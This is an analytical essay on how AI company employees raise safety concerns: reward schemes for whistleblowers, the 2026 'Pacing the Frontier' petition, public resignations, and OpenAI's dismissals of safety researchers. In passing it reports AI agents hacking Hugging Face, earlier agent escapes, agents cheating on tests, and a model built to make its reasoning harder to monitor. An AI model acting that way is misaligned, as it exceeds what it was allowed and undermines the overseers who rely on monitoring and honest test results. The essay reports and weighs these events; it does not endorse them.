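The Securities and Exchange Commission's programme is the model for paying whistleblowers. It gives them 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, and it brought in more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. SB 53 and S.1792 offer remedies for retaliation but no such reward.

The best argument for rewarding whistleblowers is that it would offset the imbalance Kokotajlo faced between a large personal loss and a benefit that goes mostly to strangers. Remedies for retaliation don't fully correct this imbalance, because even an employee who wins in court may never find another job in the industry. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that found rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. They also cite economic theory by Yehonatan Givati, in which the best reward rises with the company's gain from breaking the law and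 with the whistleblower's personal loss. In AI, both the gain and the loss could be very large.

One objection to rewards is that they attract false reports. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid only 47 people. Beri and Baker answer that a false report does little damage unless officials act on it. If officials fined companies over false reports, companies would have less reason to obey the law, because they could be fined either way. A reward programme therefore needs enough experts to reject bad tips, and critics say the SEC has only 30 to 50 people for this work. A new AI office would have to compete with AI developers to hire people who can interpret safety tests.

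Money might also weaken the moral motives that most whistleblowers seem to have, though the experimental evidence on this is conflicting. A reward could tempt employees to skip the company's own channels, or to wait while a violation and the eventual fine grow. The SEC partly addresses this by treating the date of an employee's internal report as the date they reported to the SEC, if they come to it within 120 days. Beri and Baker also warn that a very generous scheme could make companies more hostile to other oversight, such as audits. They add that people whose job is to find violations, such as auditors, may not need an extra reward.

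In AI, a more immediate problem is that current fines are too small for a share of them to replace much lost pay. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, a little over six months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer. For that share to replace ten years of pay, the fine would have to be about $19 million. The EU can impose penalties of that size or larger, but its directive doesn't require member states to pay whistleblowers.

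Rewards also don't help an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, because there is no fine to pay them from. Covering the losses of people who report such dangers, including their company shares and legal costs, would help them more than a reward would. It would also give dishonest people much less reason to invent a report.

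## Open letters, petitions and public resignations

Whistleblower law does little for employees who fear the whole industry is moving too fast, because moving fast is not illegal and no single official could slow every developer down. Employees with such broad worries have instead gone public, in groups through open letters and individually when they resign.

### What going public adds to a private report

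A report to California's attorney general informs one office about one problem, while an open letter also shows colleagues, rivals and officials how many people share a view. For example, ten engineers may each doubt a launch and believe they are alone. Once all ten have signed the same letter, each knows that the others agree and that everyone else knows it too, which game theorists call "common knowledge".

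Signing a letter is safer in a large group. If a company were willing to dismiss five people over a letter, each signatory would have a 50% chance of losing their job if ten people signed, but a 1% chance if 500 did. Organisers can reduce the risk further by collecting names privately and publishing them all at once, so that nobody has to go first, or by verifying signatories' employment and letting them sign anonymously.

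Legislators can cite an open letter in a debate, but employees' reports under SB 53 are exempt from public records law. AI company staff used letters this way in 2024, when they urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047.

Open letters rarely contain specific evidence that an outsider could check. Hundreds of people have to agree on the wording, and most of them have signed confidentiality agreements, so the letters are usually general statements of concern. A researcher who reports privately to a regulator can include evidence such as the results of a failed test.

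### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of competing AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, the employees asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

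The AI workers who signed the statement wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

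The comments that some signatories left beside their names show how much they disagreed about what to do next. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signature list that a GitHub user saved on the first day, includes these comments.

- Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development.
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down.
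- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.
- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.
- Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately.

Only a broad request could have united the signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, complained that they were "softpedaling" and said that experts who disagree about whether AI has a small or a very large chance of destroying civilisation shouldn't begin by describing its benefits. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, agreed that the language was soft but thought the organisers had made the right choice, because a blunter text would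 have attracted fewer and less senior people.

The comments contain a little first-hand evidence. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that a year earlier he wrote his own code, but now he gives Claude high-level instructions and it runs his experiments. Ethan Perez, who leads a safety team there, wrote that safety staff have to "sprint" every few months to prevent new risks. These remarks help explain why insiders are worried, but neither describes a particular failure that a regulator could investigate.

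The petition prompted others to propose specific policies. Eight days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which defined pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed within a given jurisdiction. They suggested starting with domestic regulation. Critics had asked why China would wait for the United States. Lifland and colleagues answered that slower American progress would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less capable.

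### How many employees signed

The count was 1,134 on the first day. It reached 1,224 by the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*.

On the first day, 267 people, or 24%, signed anonymously, compared with six of the 13 who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024. An employer's support probably made it easier to sign by name, but some people may still have worried about future employers or online abuse.

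The AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by the first evening. Mowshowitz reproduced his figures:

| Company | Signatures | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Both columns are unreliable. LinkedIn counts people who say they work at a company, so it can include contractors and people who have left, and it misses staff without a profile. Trask counted signatures by searching the petition's web page for each company's name, which could also pick up comments that mention the company. The saved copy of the list has slightly lower totals of 533, 330 and 191, though it may be a few hours older.

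Google's percentage is the least reliable. The staff figure of 10,219 is far too small for Google as a whole, but the people who signed as Google employees include a security chief in Google Cloud, which isn't part of DeepMind. Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed nearly 200,000 people, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. The 199 signatures are about 0.1% of that total.

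The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too large for these errors to explain. Anthropic would need more than 16,000 employees, about three times the LinkedIn figure, for its share to fall to OpenAI's. Anthropic's staff were therefore much more likely to sign than OpenAI's, but the percentages aren't reliable to the decimal place.

### Executives' signatures and OpenAI's role in the wording

The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, though he didn't say which words the company had suggested or changed.

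These executives see internal forecasts and unreleased models, so their concern about automated research is informed. Voicing it could also hurt their companies, because investors are paying for rapid growth. A company can hardly punish an engineer for signing when its chief executive has signed too.

But a petition that employers help to write is a poor test of whether employees can criticise them. "Right to Warn" asked employers to give up specific powers over their staff, and 13 people signed it. "Pacing the Frontier" asks nothing of the companies and had more than 1,100 signatures on its first day. Much else changed in the two years between them, including the technology, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of employers' support. Still, the number of signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" reveals little about how many employees would support a demand that their own company opposed.

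The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reported some of the objections. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the chief executives, "It is their company. They could just stop." Competition is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't explain why a company couldn't take smaller steps alone, such as giving evaluators more access. Other critics suspected large companies of seeking rules that would keep out newcomers, though The Next Web noted that nobody has proved that motive.

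A senior scientist's signature on a petition does not commit the company. Meta's chief scientist signed on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs for talk that was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta declined to comment on the petition and Google didn't immediately respond, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

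Chief executives have also signed warnings and then continued much as before. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as TIME reported. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year. A company can oppose one bill and still take the risk seriously, but its chief executive's signature is a poor guide to whether it will support the next proposal for binding rules.

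### What governments did next

Some members of Congress took up the petition immediately. Ted Lieu linked it to his proposal for an AI "kill switch". On 4 August, Gottheimer backed it by name and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which was more than the signatories had requested (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). Tucker (2026) reports in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the administration was already working on safety measures with companies but kept many of the details confidential.

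Other legislators emphasised what AI agents had done. On 3 September, the sponsors of three state AI laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which cited agents that cheated on tests and hacked real companies. Later that month, House members from both parties asked their leaders to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill. The petition and the Hugging Face attack were only a week apart, so their effects are hard to separate, but an attack is much more concrete evidence for a legislator to cite.

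In September, after Amodei published his essay calling for an AI slowdown, Trump rejected the idea. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, and he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings. House Speaker Mike Johnson said emergency regulation would make the United States lose the race to China, according to Duster's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The next day, Trump wrote that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

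Two weeks later, his government took a small step towards international coordination. After a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

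A channel for incidents could eventually support an agreement on pacing, because each side would need a way to raise suspected violations. But the channel doesn't measure or limit how fast either country develops AI, and there is no public evidence that the petition led to it.

### The "We Will Not Be Divided" letter

Five months before the petition, employees of Google and OpenAI had asked their companies to refuse a request from the US Defense Department. The department had wanted Anthropic to drop its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic had refused. In "We Will Not Be Divided", the employees wrote that the Pentagon was now asking Google and OpenAI to agree to what Anthropic had refused. They urged the two companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and keep the same limits.

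They thought the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in, a tactic that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The letter was meant to end that uncertainty. The organisers verified each signature but let people hide their names. By the evening of 26 February 2026, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed, Axios reported. The total later approached 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

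OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the next night, hours after the government had moved to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation that can keep a company out of defence work. Altman said that OpenAI's contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Critics thought the wording left loopholes, and within days OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentionally using its models to spy on Americans. In April, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose in classified work.

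The employees therefore failed to get the two companies to hold out together. They may have contributed to the changes in OpenAI's contract, but customers and outside critics were also complaining at the time.

Google's staff had been more successful in 2018, when thousands protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped those prohibitions in February 2025. The 2018 protesters wanted Google to give up a single contract, whereas by 2026 several companies were competing for the work, and a company that refused could expect a rival to take it.

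### Former employees and OpenAI's restructuring

Former OpenAI employees have had more influence when they addressed officials who could block something the company wanted. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to reorganise its commercial business so that the nonprofit parent would no longer control it. The business needed large investments, and OpenAI argued that investors wanted a conventional structure.

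In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Todor Markov, submitted a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission, and that OpenAI's leaders had cited that control to persuade people to join and stay. Markov supported the brief with a declaration about what leaders had told staff. This evidence was stronger than an open letter usually provides, because the former employees could describe these conversations first-hand and a false declaration can lead to prosecution for perjury. The brief helped Musk, who owned a competitor, and Markov worked for another competitor, but neither fact makes the account of those conversations false.

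Later that month, former employees joined law professors, nonprofit leaders and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, in an open letter called "Not For Private Gain". They asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities and could challenge the plan, to keep the nonprofit in control. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The company didn't credit the letter, but its statement is unusually direct evidence that outside pressure changed its plans. The campaigners wrote again that month, warning that the nonprofit might keep control on paper but lose it in practice.

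The attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring of OpenAI in October 2025 in exchange for 20 concessions. Directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when making decisions about safety and security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model.

In September 2026, the campaign assessed whether OpenAI was complying. Not For Private Gain (2026) found some evidence that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit that it had formally asked for two models to be delayed and had met no resistance. The campaign also reported several problems:

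- OpenAI had promised to have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring. After ten months, it hadn't named one. Apart from Kolter, every member of the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's.
- The committee's members work part-time, and there was no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company.
- The framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California and EU law is weaker than its older one. Under the new framework, for example, OpenAI "may" seek outside input, whereas the older one commits it to working with third parties on evaluations.
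- On 27 June, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity by agents to a test but advised that stopping the test wasn't required.

The campaigners opposed the restructuring, so they were likely to notice problems. But most of these claims come from published documents, and OpenAI could easily disprove some by naming a director or listing the committee's staff. The campaign admitted that it didn't know whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes. Former employees' knowledge goes out of date when they leave, but the concessions gave them and their allies published promises to measure the company against.

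### Four public resignations

Someone who resigns publicly doesn't need anyone else's agreement, so they can be more specific than a group. They also give up a job, which makes their concern more credible. In four of the best-known cases, the people who resigned varied widely in how much evidence they offered.

| Who resigned | Allegation | Evidence offered | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, joint head of OpenAI's Superalignment team, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the team had struggled to get computing power | Leike's own account | OpenAI disbanded the team and later created a safety committee |
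| Mrinank Sharma, head of a safeguards research team at Anthropic, February 2026 | People there constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most | None | No visible change |
| Zoë Hitzig, researcher at OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT would tempt OpenAI to exploit what users confide in it | Public facts and a comparison with Facebook | OpenAI went on with advertising |
| Caitlin Kalinowski, head of robotics hardware at OpenAI, March 2026 | OpenAI had rushed its Pentagon deal without settling limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | The timing of the deal | No further visible change, as OpenAI had already tightened its surveillance terms |

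Leike's complaint about computing power was the easiest to test, although he published no documents. In 2023, OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to that. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". Leike then joined Anthropic, a competitor, and signed "Pacing the Frontier" two years later.

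In the letter, Sharma also described a world in peril from many crises at once, and did not name any decision that Anthropic had got wrong. About two weeks later, Anthropic removed its promise to pause training. The letter gives no basis for connecting the two events.

Hitzig argued that OpenAI might handle its first advertisements responsibly and still face growing pressure to use people's private conversations to sell things. Because her argument relies on incentives rather than secrets, readers can judge it without trusting her. Her inside knowledge adds less to it than it would to a claim about a hidden test result.

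Kalinowski objected mainly to how OpenAI had made its decision, saying it should have deliberated longer. The company answered that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which doesn't rebut that complaint. The speed of the announcement supports her, but the public record doesn't show what executives discussed beforehand.

People can also read too much into a departure. Not For Private Gain argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable, and mentions in the same passage that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before it. If he left for other reasons, the timing isn't evidence of a safety problem.

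### People who speak and people who stay silent

Neither letters nor resignations show what most employees think. If 300 of a company's 10,000 employees sign a letter, 3,000 might agree with it and only one in ten of them signed, or 300 might agree and all of them signed. People may stay silent because they disagree, are afraid, are busy or never saw the letter.

Worried employees are more likely to resign, which distorts outsiders' impressions of the people who stay. For example, a safety team of 30 might include 20 people who are worried about the company's conduct. If half of them leave, along with one of the other ten, then 10 of the 11 people who left (91%) were worried, compared with 67% of the original team. Among the 19 who remain, 53% are worried. A journalist who interviews only the former employees will overestimate concern on the original team, and a company that surveys its remaining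 staff will find that concern has fallen, although nobody has changed their mind.

Current staff may want to believe their work is safe. Former staff can speak more freely, but they may resent their old employer or work for a competitor.

A confidential survey by an outside body would be better evidence of what staff think than a petition. The body could ask everyone whether managers had ignored a safety concern in the past year and whether they would feel safe reporting another. It would need to publish the response rate, because if only a tenth of the staff answered, their views might not represent everyone else's, which is much the same problem a petition has.

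## How companies respond to criticism from their staff

When an employee criticizes a company, its response may fix the problem the employee described. The response also shows the remaining staff what consequences they would likely face for speaking up.

### From agreement to dismissal

Sometimes a company accepts the criticism. In 2024, Altman apologised for OpenAI's exit agreements and agreed with Jan Leike that the company had more to do on safety. Apologising is easy, so it matters more whether the company then changes a policy. OpenAI did, by releasing most former staff from their promises not to criticise it.

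A company can also endorse a criticism in general terms without committing to anything, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the July 2026 petition on pacing AI research.

Companies dispute some criticism, and they are sometimes right to, since employees can be mistaken or know only some of the facts. They may ignore a warning, and outsiders rarely hear about this unless something later goes wrong. They may also reorganise the critic's team or dismiss the critic.

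A company can do several of these at once. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and a week later said it agreed with their recommendations.

### What would show that a dismissal was retaliation

Employers seldom record that they dismissed someone for raising a concern, and the employee may also have broken a rule. A useful test is whether the company would have dismissed the employee if they had never criticised it.

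Records of how the company reached its decision would be the best evidence of whether it was retaliating. If managers complained about an employee's criticism and then looked for a rule the employee had broken, that would point strongly to retaliation. Retaliation would be less likely if the security team traced a leak to an account before it knew whose account it was.

The next best evidence is how the company treated other people who did the same thing. Suppose 40 employees exchanged disappearing messages with outside researchers, and ten of them had criticised the company's safety work. The company dismisses four of the 40, including three critics. If it had chosen without regard to criticism, it would have dismissed three or more critics only about 4% of the time. The comparison is fair only if the 30 employees who hadn't criticised the company's safety work had similar contact with outsiders.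 Safety researchers talk to outside experts more than most engineers do, so they have more opportunities to break a rule about such contact, whether or not they criticise anyone.

Weaker clues include whether the company had written the rule down beforehand, whether it gave a warning first, and whether its explanation stayed the same. Timing is an unreliable clue because safety researchers at a frontier developer raise concerns so often that almost any dismissal will come soon after one.

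A dismissal can frighten other staff even if it wasn't retaliation. If colleagues don't know which rule someone broke, they may avoid anything that resembles what that person did.

### OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

Tomek Korbak studied how to keep models' chains of thought readable and was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, also worked on that investigation and on testing models for misaligned behaviour. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made popular.

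The events leading to the three researchers' dismissal began on 1 September 2026, when The Information published an article about OpenAI's new Astra model, which was said to use a design that made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to find the source. Later that month, its security team called the researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. These details come from *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the team found that the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was one of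 the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI dismissed three researchers on 1 October. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and described a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Critics called it the firing of whistleblowers the same day, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026). Almost nothing was known about the reasons at that point.

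On 8 October, the three fired employees published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The company replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported. It also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

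Korbak, Wang and Balesni described their dismissals in the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* and in posts on X.

| Researcher | The reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR. Managers gave no details and put nothing in writing. | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still working out. |
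| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets. | He never shared company secrets. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he sent out. |
| Wang | She opened an executive's email. | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. |

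All three deny being The Information's source. They write that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree to limits on models whose reasoning nobody can read. That is a plausible reason not to leak, although someone alarmed by Astra's design might have wanted the public to know about it.

### How well each account fits the evidence

OpenAI's account and Korbak's differ less than they appear. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company did not link the dismissals to contact with METR. But OpenAI also told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the three employees' work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests the work with that group was part of the complaint, as Korbak says.

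The disappearing messages could support either side. Someone investigating a serious hack has good reason not to leave a permanent record on a phone that could be stolen, and so does someone leaking secrets. Deleting the messages removed evidence that might have cleared the researchers or proved OpenAI's case. OpenAI hasn't published a written rule against discussing company business this way, but if it had one, the researchers may have broken it whatever the messages contained.

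Koch and two co-authors note that the dismissals came less than three weeks after Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and two days after OpenAI signed the White House accord. The contrast is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it isn't good evidence of retaliation. The search for the leaker started with an article from 1 September, before either promise. This sequence fits an effort to find a leaker better than punishment for a particular complaint.

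It doesn't explain why OpenAI suspected these three. The Wall Street Journal said they had campaigned inside the company to keep AI systems' workings visible and open to outside scrutiny. Anyone investigating a leak about a less readable model might suspect the people who had argued most strongly against such models. That would be a reasonable place to start, but critics would then face more scrutiny than colleagues who shared just as much with outsiders and had never complained. It is therefore crucial to know whether OpenAI also examined the phones of other people who knew about Astra's design.

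Wang's explanation is the easiest to check. Her requests to the IT department should have dates, and the email system should have a record of what she opened and when. If the records match her account, dismissing her for opening the emails looks harsh. But if she opened many emails over several weeks, the company's case is much stronger.

In October, members of Congress called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers don't claim to have exposed wrongdoing. They say that they revealed no secrets and were doing their jobs, and that OpenAI punished them for arguing about safety and working closely with outside experts. California's whistleblower laws mainly protect reports to officials and managers, so dismissing someone for talking to METR could be legal even if it weakens outside oversight. The laws might give more protection to Balesni's discussions with executives and board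 members, depending on which dangers he raised.

### What OpenAI hasn't disclosed

OpenAI's public statements leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the dismissals:

- what information each researcher shared, with whom, and whether any of it caused harm
- which rules they broke, and whether OpenAI had written those rules before the conduct in question
- whether it dismissed or warned anyone else for similar conduct
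- whether it found the source of the Astra article
- who made the decision, and whether the board's Safety and Security Committee knew beforehand

The researchers also mention rumours inside OpenAI about a "shared board-level memo". They say nobody raised this with them before their dismissal, so they had no chance to respond.

OpenAI has some reason to stay silent. Describing a leaked design could leak it again, and employers often avoid discussing former staff. Espionage is also a real risk. On 9 October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. But OpenAI could quote the rule the researchers broke without revealing anything about a model, and could give each of them its reasons in writing. Korbak says the company gave him nothing in writing, and Balesni has publicly invited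 it to write to him.

### The three recommendations and what followed

The letter asked OpenAI to do three things:

1. Keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or restrict it.
2. Keep its most advanced models monitorable. For as long as safety depends on reading a model's reasoning, Korbak and colleagues think that no frontier company should go ahead with changes that make it harder to read.
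3. Support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety organisations, and set out clearly how employees may work with them.

The research leader's memo said OpenAI "strongly" agreed. Events have partly supported the company on outside auditors. METR is one of the organisations that OpenAI chose for its embedded assessments in November, and OpenAI has so far not used the dismissals to cut METR off, which was the researchers' worst fear. But the auditors' access is still much narrower than Altman promised.

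Keeping models monitorable will be harder. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Two days later, according to Koch, the company released GPT-6 Astra, which it acknowledges is harder to monitor. An agreement among companies might prevent such a race, but a company can't persuade its rivals to accept limits if its own staff are afraid to talk to them. Balesni was working on this kind of agreement when OpenAI dismissed him.

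OpenAI has written some rules on contact with evaluators, including a section on employee discussions in the protocols it published for the November assessments. Written rules, such as the limits on Apollo Research's conversations with staff, meet the request for clarity because employees no longer have to guess what is allowed. But the researchers had wanted clear rules so that they could keep frequent, informal contact with outside experts, and these rules restrict it.

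The effect on the remaining staff is hard to measure. Wang wrote that the message to them was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Forlini reported continued controversy inside OpenAI, which suggests that people were at least still arguing about the dismissals. The direct claims of fear come from the three people who lost their jobs, who know the company well and presumably still have friends there but also have a dispute with it. A count of how often staff contacted outside researchers before and after October would be more reliable evidence.

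None of the three appears to have sued OpenAI, and its board and safety committees don't appear to have answered the letter publicly.

### Questions from Congress, and an earlier warning

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman. According to Constantin, they asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any answers.

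The letter also cited a more serious allegation, reported by The New York Times. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI didn't mention these warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Casar in August.

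If this account is accurate, it is better evidence than the October dismissals that commercial pressure can override safety staff. The warning was specific, it went to people who could act on it, and the attack later showed it was right. In late October OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This supports the two employees' view that better monitoring was possible. Nobody has alleged that OpenAI punished them. When a company ignores a correct warning but doesn't punish the employee who gave it, the employee has no claim for retaliation and the danger remains.

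### The dismissals of Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024, The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* named Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had also spent time on safety. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it wasn't clear what the two had allegedly leaked.

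Aschenbrenner gave his account in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023 he had written an internal memo warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with some board members. He said that this angered the company's leaders and that human resources gave him a formal warning. When OpenAI dismissed him months later, he said, it told him that the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again.

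OpenAI's official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was the alleged leak. He said he had shared a brainstorming document about preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers after removing sensitive material, and that this was normal at the time. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company reportedly pointed to a line about planning for AGI (AI that can match people at most work) by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI's leaders had discussed similar dates in public.

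OpenAI later said that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work. Izmailov has not given a comparable account in public, so outsiders know much less about his case.

Office politics is another possible explanation. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had helped the board remove Altman for a few days in November 2023. A manager who distrusted Sutskever's allies might have judged a minor leak severely even without the memo.

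Aschenbrenner's allegation is stronger than those of the researchers dismissed in 2026. He says the company told him that an internal warning to the board contributed to its decision to dismiss him. His own account is the only evidence of that conversation, but confirmation from a document or witness would be close to proof of retaliation. The 2026 researchers say OpenAI objected to their contact with outsiders, which a company can restrict for legitimate reasons.

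In both cases, OpenAI accused safety researchers of giving information to outsiders, and the researchers replied that such contact was normal. The company may be using vague secrecy rules against its critics, or researchers who work closely with outsiders may be more likely to break real rules. Either way, OpenAI had more than two years after the 2024 dispute to clarify its rules, and its staff still disagreed about them in 2026.

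In a third dispute, which didn't involve a leak, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed letting ChatGPT produce erotica, The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, and she called the accusation "absolutely false". Her opposition to the feature doesn't settle whether the accusation was true.

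### The closure of safety teams

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's joint leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned. The company said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups to help them meet its safety goals. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over much of the alignment work but left for Anthropic that August to concentrate on alignment. Fortune reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by then.

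OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team when Miles Brundage left in October 2024. Its public comments were mainly about his departure rather than why the company no longer needed a separate team. In early 2026 it also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which promoted OpenAI's stated goal of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. The team's seven members moved to other teams, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. A spokesperson described the change as a routine reorganisation.

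OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could help cause catastrophes, changed leaders repeatedly. The company moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, announced in April 2025 that he had left the role weeks earlier to become an intern on a healthcare team. He said he chose the move because he wanted to write code again.

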